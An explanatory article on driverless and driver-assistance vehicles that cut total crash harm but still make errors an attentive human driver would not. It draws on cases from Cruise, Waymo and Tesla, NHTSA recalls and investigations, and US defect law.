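# Machines that are safer on average but fail where a competent person would not: defect, fairness and public acceptance

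## What it means to be safer on average and still fail where people do not

Machines have taken over some tasks in which mistakes can injure people, such as driving taxis and looking for fractures in X-rays. Some of these machines cause less harm overall than the people who used to do the work, but make mistakes that almost no attentive person would make. Lawyers, philosophers and regulators disagree about whether such a machine is legally defective, whether the people it hurts have a fair complaint even though it reduces total harm, and how many of these mistakes the public will tolerate. Most of the examples involve driverless cars.

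One such failure happened in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, when a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into the back of a city bus. The bus had done nothing unusual. It pulled out from a stop into the lane ahead of the car and then slowed down. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, injuring nobody.

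The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The car's sensors detected both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the front one from view. The software kept predicting that the front section would move forward with the traffic, on the assumption that the rear would follow. The car responded to that prediction even though the rear section was visibly slowing down.

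A human driver behind a slowing bus looks at the back of the bus. Yet this car belonged to a Cruise fleet that, by the company's own count, had 54 percent fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than human drivers in comparable surroundings, and 73 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

A machine can be safer than people on average and still fail where a competent person would not, because the two claims rest on different comparisons. *Aggregate safety* is the total harm a system causes per unit of use, compared with people doing the same task. For cars the unit is usually a mile. Waymo (2026), the largest American robotaxi company, reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. The human figure covers everyone who drives, including people who are drunk, sleepy or reading their phones. An *inhuman failure*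 is an error that a competent, attentive person in the same situation would almost never make, so it compares the machine with one good driver at one moment.

A system has a *positive risk balance* if it causes less harm overall than human operators would. Germany's transport ministry (BMVI) published an early official version of this condition in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The commission held that a state may license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, and that if it does, the risks technology cannot remove are no reason to refuse a license. Koopman and Widen, who write about automated vehicle safety, accept this condition as one of several. They also want cars that do not drive negligently, and limits on *risk transfer*, in which total harm falls but some group faces more risk than before.

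### Who is spared and who is killed

Suppose that human drivers in some region cause 100 deaths a year, and that machines doing the same driving would cause 40. Suppose also that 25 of those 40 people would have died anyway, in crashes no driver could have avoided, such as when a child runs out from behind a van. The other 15 are *new victims*, people killed by the machines who would have been unharmed with a human driving. The machines therefore save 75 of the original 100 people but kill 15 others. The net gain of 60 lives is correct, but that figure alone doesn't show that there are any new victims.

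We cannot tell from the two totals how large the exchange is. If all 40 people the machines kill would have died anyway, the machines spare 60 people and kill nobody who would otherwise have lived. If none of the 40 would have died, the machines spare all 100 and kill 40 others. In general, if *k* people die either way, the machines spare 100 − *k* people and kill 40 − *k* who would otherwise have lived, and the difference is always 60.

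In a 2013 essay on the site of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS), the philosopher Patrick Lin imagined driverless cars halving the 32,000 annual road deaths in America. The net saving of 16,000 could mean that 20,000 people were saved and 4,000 others died who would otherwise have lived, while 12,000 would have died either way. An essay on the blog of ANSI, the American standards institute, says driverless cars will shrink the set of people who get hurt but also "move the set", so that it includes some people who would not have been hurt before.

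Nobody can list the 75, because they got home safely. The 40 can be named, but investigators will often be unable to tell which of them are the 15, since that depends on what some other driver would have done. Inhuman failures are the clearest exception. If a car kills someone through an error that an attentive driver would almost never make, that person is very probably a new victim. Machines also brake, merge and choose routes differently from people, so some ordinary crashes will happen to different people than before. The 15 therefore include more than the victims of inhuman failures.

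People who argue publicly about driverless cars are often looking at different parts of this sum. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, published by the security researcher Bruce Schneier in December 2025, presented two such arguments. A neurosurgeon had written in *The New York Times* that the cars were a "public health breakthrough", arguing that more than 39,000 Americans had died on the roads in a year and that when a drug works this well, doctors stop the trial early and give it to everyone. A writer with a book on automated driving also compared the cars to a drug trial but reached the opposite view, arguing that a drug company could not excuse deaths in its trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway.

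The neurosurgeon has the stronger argument on the arithmetic. Doctors who monitor a trial compare deaths among treated and untreated patients, and they do not stop the trial at the first death. But patients in a trial have agreed to take the drug, and the 15 may include people who were only crossing the street.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper that Schneier also quoted, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Cruise's first million miles could support a claim about minor collisions but almost none about deaths.

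### Careless errors, and errors that nobody makes

The definition of inhuman failure uses an attentive person as its standard, so it covers two kinds of error that people often confuse. The first kind is errors that nobody makes, not even a driver who is looking at a phone, such as responding to the imagined front of a bus. The second is errors that are rare among attentive people but common among careless ones, such as driving into a stopped fire engine. In September 2026 police in Ventura County, California, arrested a man for driving under the influence after his Tesla went through road flares and struck a firefighter and a fire truck, according to FireRescue1's *Tesla driver crashes into emergency scene, seriously injuring Calif. firefighter* (2026). The car's software may have played a part, but impaired drivers also hit fire trucks in cars without such software.

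When a machine makes an error that careless people also make, the manufacturer can argue in its defence that people make it more often, but this defence isn't available for an error that nobody makes. It can be hard to tell which kind of error caused a real crash. To a bystander, the Cruise crash looked like a careless driver rear-ending a bus, and only an investigation of the software showed that the cause was an error even careless drivers don't make.

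The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied how common careless errors are among real drivers. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) started from the finding that driver error is the final failure in the chain of events in 94 percent of crashes, then asked what kind of error it was. Their sample of more than 5,000 police-reported crashes represents American crashes serious enough to require both a tow truck and an ambulance.

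In 10 percent of the crashes, a driver was drunk, drugged, ill or asleep. Another 23 percent happened only because a driver was distracted, had a poor view or noticed the danger too late. Bad decisions, often speeding or an illegal manoeuvre, played a part in 41 percent. Poor handling of the car, such as swerving the wrong way or overcorrecting, played a part in 23 percent, and misjudging what someone else on the road would do played a part in 17 percent. The last three figures overlap because one crash can have several causes. A great deal of this is carelessness, though careful people misjudge gaps too. A machine gains much of its advantage by never drinking or looking away.

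The researchers estimated that about a third of crashes would disappear if every vehicle drove itself and automation removed all the crashes due to incapacity or to sensing errors alone. The other two-thirds could remain if designers let the cars take the same risks people take, such as driving as fast as passengers would like.

That third is an estimate of crashes removed, not crashes added. In the earlier example, it would count some of the 75 and leave out the 15. It also assumes that sensors work perfectly and systems never malfunction, as IIHS acknowledged in its summary, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020). The same summary describes a fatal crash that began with a sensing failure. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system at first had trouble identifying her, then failed to predict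 that she would cross, and then failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre.

### Why a machine's errors differ from a person's

Driving software learns much of what it does from recorded examples. Engineers adjust it until its outputs fit the examples, and in the process it learns patterns that hold across them. People learn patterns too, but they can also use general knowledge when a situation does not match those patterns. Someone who has never seen an articulated bus still knows that the front half cannot drive off without the back half.

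The patterns cover rare situations poorly, because the examples include few of them or none. Cruise's cars met articulated buses every day and had never hit one before the crash. According to Cruise, the crash required a particular combination of circumstances: both sections of the bus were visible at first and then only one, the car had a certain position and speed, and the bus slowed within a few seconds of its front disappearing from view. Each such combination is very unlikely, but there are a great many of them, and a growing fleet meets more. Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities in the summer of 2026, and its cars kept running into situations they were not prepared for, as The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported.

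Every car in a fleet runs the same program, so they all share its flaws. Cruise's filing with NHTSA covered 300 units and reported the defect in all of them. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) noted that the regulator also found the flaw in every car in this recall.

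Human errors do not repeat in this way. Suppose human drivers overlook one lane closure in a thousand, more or less at random, and a robotaxi fleet misreads one layout of cones in a thousand. The error rates are the same, but when a human driver misses a closure, the next driver will almost certainly see it. When the software misreads a layout, car after car will drive in until somebody changes the software or keeps the fleet away.

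Software updates can spread a fault through a fleet as quickly as they spread a fix. Cruise updated all its cars within two days of one hitting the bus, faster than any driving school could retrain its drivers. But the fault had also come from a software update, released on 12 January 2023, and the cars drove around San Francisco with it for ten weeks before a bus happened to pull out in a way that triggered it.

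### The legal terms

Cruise reported a "defect" to the regulator as part of a *recall*, a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect, which for software is usually an update. In an injury lawsuit, a *defect* is instead the legal finding that a product is not as safe as the law requires, and product liability depends on that finding.

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a cracked brake line in one car out of thousands. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to give users the instructions or cautions that would have made the product reasonably safe.

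Courts also need a way to decide whether a product is safe enough. Under the *consumer expectations test*, which is the basis of European law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may reasonably expect. Most American courts judge designs by the *risk-utility test*, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have prevented more harm than it cost. Both tests can require a lot of technical evidence. The *malfunction inference* requires less, because it lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident without proof of the exact fault, so an injured cyclist does not have to find the faulty line of code.

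## Waymo's robotaxis: fewer injury crashes, and recalls over school buses and closed lanes

Waymo is the easiest robotaxi company for outsiders to check because it is the only one in America that publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. It has filed at least eight safety recalls since February 2024, most of them for things an attentive driver would almost never do.

### What the crash figures count

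Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in about 180 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Average human drivers covering the same distance would have been in about 1,020, or 3.77 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 82 percent lower. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers. The figures include every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

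Waymo's own researchers built the human benchmark from crashes that police had recorded in the counties where the company operates. They kept only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and divided by the miles people drove there. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. This weighting can change the benchmark considerably. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a driverless service in San Francisco that moved into busier areas when it opened commercially. After the move, the human crash rate for its mix of streets was more than 30 percent above the county average.

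The researchers also raised the human figure to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent of the total. That correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

In July 2026, researchers at IIHS, the insurers' institute, made a separate check, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They reviewed the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates. Until NHTSA changed its rules in 2025, companies had to report even minor incidents as crashes, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have called the police about. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard, and Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of those, over about 50 million miles.

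*Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. They ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than people did. The overall result varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study isn't wholly independent, because the mileage data came from Waymo. But people with no stake in the company decided which crashes to count, and they reached nearly the same injury figure.

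The average is hard to doubt, then, at least for injuries on city streets.

The figures exclude freeway driving. They also include no separate death rate, because the cars have driven too few miles. Scanlon and colleagues put the American average at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of average driving would produce about three. The figures pool every version of the software, so a fault that lasted ten weeks barely affects them. They also don't compare the cars with alert, sober drivers. Waymo has a model of how such a driver reacts in a given situation, but it can't use the model to calculate a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

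Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Most of the incidents that led to Waymo's recalls since late 2025 were of this kind.

### A towed truck, a utility pole and some gates

On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The pickup was at an angle behind the tow truck, across a turn lane and part of a traffic lane. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the two trucks kept pointing in different directions. The collisions did minor damage and hurt nobody. Waymo updated its cars over the following month and filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February 2024.

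This is plainly not a mistake a person would make, because a person who sees a tow truck knows that the towed vehicle will follow it, whichever way that vehicle faces. Cruise's software made much the same mistake with the two halves of the articulated bus. The second collision is unsurprising, since the cars shared the same flaw.

The next recall followed a crash on 21 May 2024, also in Phoenix. An empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley to collect a passenger when it drove into a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found that its software had given the pole a low "damage score", underrating the harm a collision would do, and that its map didn't mark a hard edge along the alley. The company corrected both and recalled 672 vehicles that June. People often hit utility poles because they are skidding, reversing or looking elsewhere, but a driver who sees a pole doesn't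 judge that a car can safely touch it.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which caused injuries. It had fixed the software in November 2024. When NHTSA began investigating the collisions in 2024, it said that some involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid, which closely fits the definition of an inhuman failure. The gates are a better example than the chains, since anyone could easily miss a thin chain across a driveway.

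### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered right around the corner of the bus, turned left across the front of the bus, and turned left again to drive away along the other side. Children were getting off the bus as the car passed.

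Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

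Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. Its engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way. On 2 December, after finishing the repair, it decided to file a recall.

The violations continued after Waymo told the Austin school district about the new software. The district reported five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, which took until 17 November to reach every car. An incident on 1 December, which the district described to Fox Business, happened after every car had it. The district also complained, in a letter that Transport Topics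 quoted, that a car had set off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

The violation that investigators have published the most detail about happened on 12 January 2026 and was partly a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reconstructs it from video. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

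The Waymo car at first behaved better than the traffic around it, waiting while four other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. It drove past only after a person gave it the wrong answer, and a fifth vehicle followed it.

Human drivers very often pass stopped school buses illegally. A national association of state school-transport directors asks bus drivers to count the violations they see on one day of the year. In 2019, 130,963 bus drivers in 39 states counted 95,319 violations, or about three for every four buses. At that rate, there would be more than 17 million in a 180-day school year. For 2022–23, the association estimated 43.5 million nationwide.

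Waymo said that its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The claim may well be true, but checking it requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and nobody has published a count of those encounters.

Millions of people illegally pass stopped school buses, mostly because they are impatient or inattentive, or don't know that the rule applies to oncoming traffic. A competent, attentive driver almost never does this, so it still fits the definition of an inhuman failure, though it belongs with careless errors rather than errors nobody makes. The Waymo cars did it in a stranger way: they stopped for the bus, then moved out of its way while children were crossing. Hardly any driver who had already done the hard part, noticing the bus and stopping, would then do that.

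People also seem to learn from being caught. An Austin school police official said in late 2025 that 98 percent of drivers who received one violation never received another. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is a bit unfair, because its whole fleet counts as one driver and meets far more buses than any commuter does. Still, unlike a ticketed driver's behavior, Waymo's software changes only when engineers find the right fault.

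In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to check whether an earlier recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished its update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which also reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Few if any of the 19 can be the later incidents, because Topka (2025) already mentioned 19 in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If so, the first update was not enough and something later may have been, though the evidence is modest because the period without citations includes the summer holidays.

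### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo's cars hit no one when they passed all those school buses. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, but the car may have done nothing wrong.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a crash during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A child heading for the school ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and the Waymo car struck the child, causing minor injuries.

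Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the child was better off with the machine driving.

However, the model compares only reactions and assumes a starting speed of 17 mph. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might already have been going more slowly. A car braking from 12 mph needs about half the distance of one braking from 17, so a slower driver might not have hit the child. NHTSA is examining whether the car used appropriate caution, including in its speed, given the school, the hour and the children nearby.

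Plenty of attentive people would have been driving at 17 mph on that street, and some of them would have hit the child. On the known facts, a competent person could have failed in the same way, and the child is probably not a new victim of automation. In the school-bus cases, the software was clearly at fault, but nobody was hurt.

### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recalls in 2026 mostly concerned faster roads. In May it reported that on these roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, even when the water could be too deep to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By then Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent repair. Of the recalled faults, this one is the most like a human error, because sober, attentive people misjudge floodwater every year, and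 some drown.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car failed to recognise a closure on a freeway ramp and drove past it, and five more such events followed on 19 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. There were further incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in May. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. At other times it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, and the car drove into the zone at speed.

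Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 units in June. On 16 June it began installing software meant to detect construction zones and keep the cars out of them, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall entry.

In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after more of its cars entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls that the company filed on 19 November. One is for cars that, in what Waymo called unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this and was still working on a remedy.

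Drunk and distracted people drive into closed lanes, and a sober driver may swerve past a cone to avoid a crash. But someone who swerves into a work zone notices and slows down. An attentive driver would not carry on at speed between the cones and the workers, so under either of Waymo's explanations these failures are unlike those of an attentive human driver. Five missed closures in one day also look more like one recurring fault than five separate lapses.

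The other November recall concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. After a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car had a collision. Any adult would have remembered that the officer was still there. The fault is similar to the one in Cruise's car, which lost track of a bus once part of it was hidden. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

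Incidents of the same kind continued after both the school-bus repair and the June freeway repair. A likely reason is that "enters construction zones" describes an outcome that many different arrangements of cones, signs and traffic can cause. Engineers can remove the causes they have found and leave others that no car has met yet. The 82 percent is also no reassurance about the freeway failures, because Waymo's figures exclude freeways.

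### What counts as a defect in recall law

After IIHS published its study, the head of an association of state highway safety officials said that people should judge this technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident (Smart Cities Dive), but recall law does not use that standard.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines a defect to include any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. It defines safety as protection of the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and of death or injury in an accident. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall.

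Federal courts clarified the definition of a defect in two 1970s cases that the government brought against General Motors. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, the appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation. The number need only be more than negligible, and the threshold depends partly on how serious the failures are. In a 1977 case about steering parts, General Motors argued that the failures had injured few people. The court answered that the Act exists to prevent injuries before they happen.

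Under the Act and these cases, whether a vehicle has a defect does not depend on whether it is safer overall than the alternatives. If the car model with the best crash record in the country has a brake hose that sometimes splits, the maker still has to recall it.

Waymo's recalls follow the same reasoning. In the school-bus filing, the company wrote that passing a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision "relative to remaining stationary". This compares the car with the same car behaving properly, not with a human driver. NHTSA's one-sentence explanation for the construction-zone recall was that driving through a closed zone increases the risk of a crash. A narrow failure can therefore be a safety defect however safe the fleet is on average.

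A manufacturer could argue that a risk is not "unreasonable" if human drivers create a larger one in the same situation. For school buses, it could cite tens of millions of violations by human drivers. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and Waymo still filed the recall. But Waymo filed all of these recalls itself, so no judge had to rule on the argument, and a company that depends on regulators' goodwill has reasons to recall a product even when it thinks it could win in court.

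A recall also doesn't settle what the company owes someone its car has hurt. The Act requires manufacturers to repair vehicles, but federal courts have held that injured people can't sue for damages under it. They have to sue under state law and show that the product was defective by that state's test and that the defect caused their injury. A filing with NHTSA may help them show that the product was defective, if the court admits it as evidence, but it can't show that the fault it describes played a part in a particular crash.

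So far, Waymo's recalls have mostly concerned failures that hurt nobody, and most of its roughly 180 injury crashes are not linked to any recall. If the family of the child in Santa Monica sued, the school-bus recall would do little to help them, because no bus was involved. They would have to argue that 17 mph was too fast for a street full of children.

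## Tesla's Autopilot and crashes into stopped vehicles

At about 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a fire truck at roughly 70 mph on Interstate 680 in Contra Costa County, California. The truck was stopped across the road because its crew was dealing with an earlier crash. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who was in the driver's seat, died, and his brother Caleb, sitting beside him, was seriously injured. Tesla settled the resulting lawsuit on confidential terms in September 2026, avoiding a jury trial, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026).

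Autopilot combines cruise control that slows for traffic ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. Unlike a robotaxi, a Tesla on Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road and takes over when necessary. The car industry calls this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5. So when a Tesla on Autopilot hits a stopped truck, the software has failed to stop the car and the driver has failed to step in.

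### Why the car does not stop

Many driver-assistance systems use radar, which measures how fast an object is approaching. When a car is travelling at 65 mph, its radar detects a stopped fire truck approaching at 65 mph, but it detects bridges, overhead signs, guard rails and drain covers approaching at that speed too. Older car radars measured height and direction too coarsely to distinguish a truck in the lane from a sign above it. Engineers therefore programmed these systems to give little weight to stationary objects, so that cars wouldn't brake for every bridge or sign.

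This works well in ordinary traffic. When the car in front stops, the radar has already tracked it in motion, and the software has already classified it as a vehicle. But a fire truck that parked ten minutes earlier has never moved within the radar's range. It may also come into view late, when the car in front changes lanes to avoid it.

Cameras can fill the gap only if the software recognises what they show. It was trained mostly on ordinary traffic, where vehicles are seen from behind and in daylight. A ladder truck parked sideways at 4 a.m. with its lights flashing looks quite different. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla about software updates meant to improve detection of emergency lights in the dark. In an early fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, a Tesla hit a tractor-trailer on a clear, dry day. NHTSA calculated that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven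 seconds. Tesla said at the time that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky.

Tesla began leaving radar out of new American cars in 2021, so radar filtering can't explain all of the crashes. With any sensor, engineers have to decide how much evidence of an obstacle should make the car brake. If they require too little, the car brakes unnecessarily, and the driver behind may run into it. Tesla owners filed 354 complaints of unexpected braking over nine months in 2021 and 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation. NHTSA closed it in 2026, after reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, with 3 more in early 2026.

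The driver is supposed to catch what the software misses, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) describes a 2013 trial in which Google employees commuted in cars with an advanced highway-assistance system while cameras filmed them. One worked on a laptop, another put on makeup, and a third slept for 27 minutes at 60 mph. Nobody crashed, but Google abandoned the product and concentrated on building a car that needed no driver, a project that became Waymo.

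Researchers are not sure why attention fades. One explanation is that people normally learn from the consequences of small lapses, such as drifting toward the next lane, and a system that corrects those lapses keeps them from learning.

Better software can therefore fail to make the car safer. Suppose the software misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000, and the driver is looking away one time in 50. The car then hits one stopped vehicle in 50,000. Engineers improve the software until it misses only one in 10,000. The driver, who now almost never has to step in, looks away one time in five, so the car still hits one in 50,000.

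### What NHTSA found

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after eleven reported crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. By June 2022, when the agency moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, its list had grown to sixteen crashes. Some of the new cases involved the trucks that shield road workers from traffic.

All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind Autopilot was meant for. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). At 65 mph a car covers about 760 feet in that time, roughly twice the distance an alert driver needs to stop. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

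NHTSA had detailed data on what the driver did in eleven of the crashes. All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine had received no attention alert before the final minute, and four of those nine had received none since last switching Autopilot on. Most of the drivers were apparently doing what Tesla's monitoring required, but it checked for hands on the wheel, and a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere.

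Tesla could blame these crashes on drivers who ignored the instructions. NHTSA said that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse from how the system works.

The agency then widened the investigation to 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It examined video, vehicle data and other records in depth for 446 crashes. It relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions for the other 510, though it had videos and logs for some. It set aside 489 of the 956 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, there was too little information, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation.

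That left 467 crashes. In 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road. In 111, the driver had turned off the automatic steering, apparently without realising it, while the speed control stayed on. In the remaining 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes:

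| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react in 59 of the 109 crashes. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could tell how the driver responded, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

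Some of the crashes involved hazards other than stopped vehicles. In July 2023 a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, killing someone. In March 2023 another Model Y, in North Carolina, hit a child who was getting off a school bus. An attentive driver could have seen both hazards.

NHTSA studied only crashes, so its data exclude drivers who looked up, saw a fire truck and braked in time. The figures therefore don't show how often Autopilot misses a stopped vehicle or how often drivers correct it. In the crashes NHTSA studied, the driver usually had time to prevent the collision.

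NHTSA also compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an industry outlier. Autopilot did a lot of the driving but had a weak system for keeping the driver engaged. When drivers tried to steer, Autopilot resisted, and its automatic steering switched off if they persisted. Competing systems let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed. The agency objected to the name "Autopilot" as well, because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

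### The recall and what followed

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, covering every model it had built with any version of Autopilot. The company wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that the controls on its automatic steering "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It added that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

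So the recall treated Autopilot's inadequate supervision of the driver as the defect, not the software's failure to stop for a fire truck. The repair was a software update that added more prominent alerts, stricter attention checks, and a suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Waymo could not have made this kind of repair after its cars passed stopped school buses, because its cars have no driver to warn.

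NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to check whether the recall had worked. It had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars. Nine were frontal, and none of the 20 had caused a reported injury. NHTSA wrote in its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), that when its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software. One part of the repair was optional on cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it off again, even while driving.

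By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether the update keeps drivers watching the road. NHTSA opened a second inquiry to find that out, and it seems to be still open more than two years later.

The agency has meanwhile been investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires a supervising driver. In March 2026 it upgraded an investigation covering about 3.2 million cars to the stage that typically comes before a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

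### Tesla's claim that Autopilot is safer

Tesla has long argued that cars using Autopilot crash less often. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, compared with one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it. It put the American average at one per 702,000 miles. On these figures, a driver using Autopilot goes about nine times as far between crashes as the average American driver.

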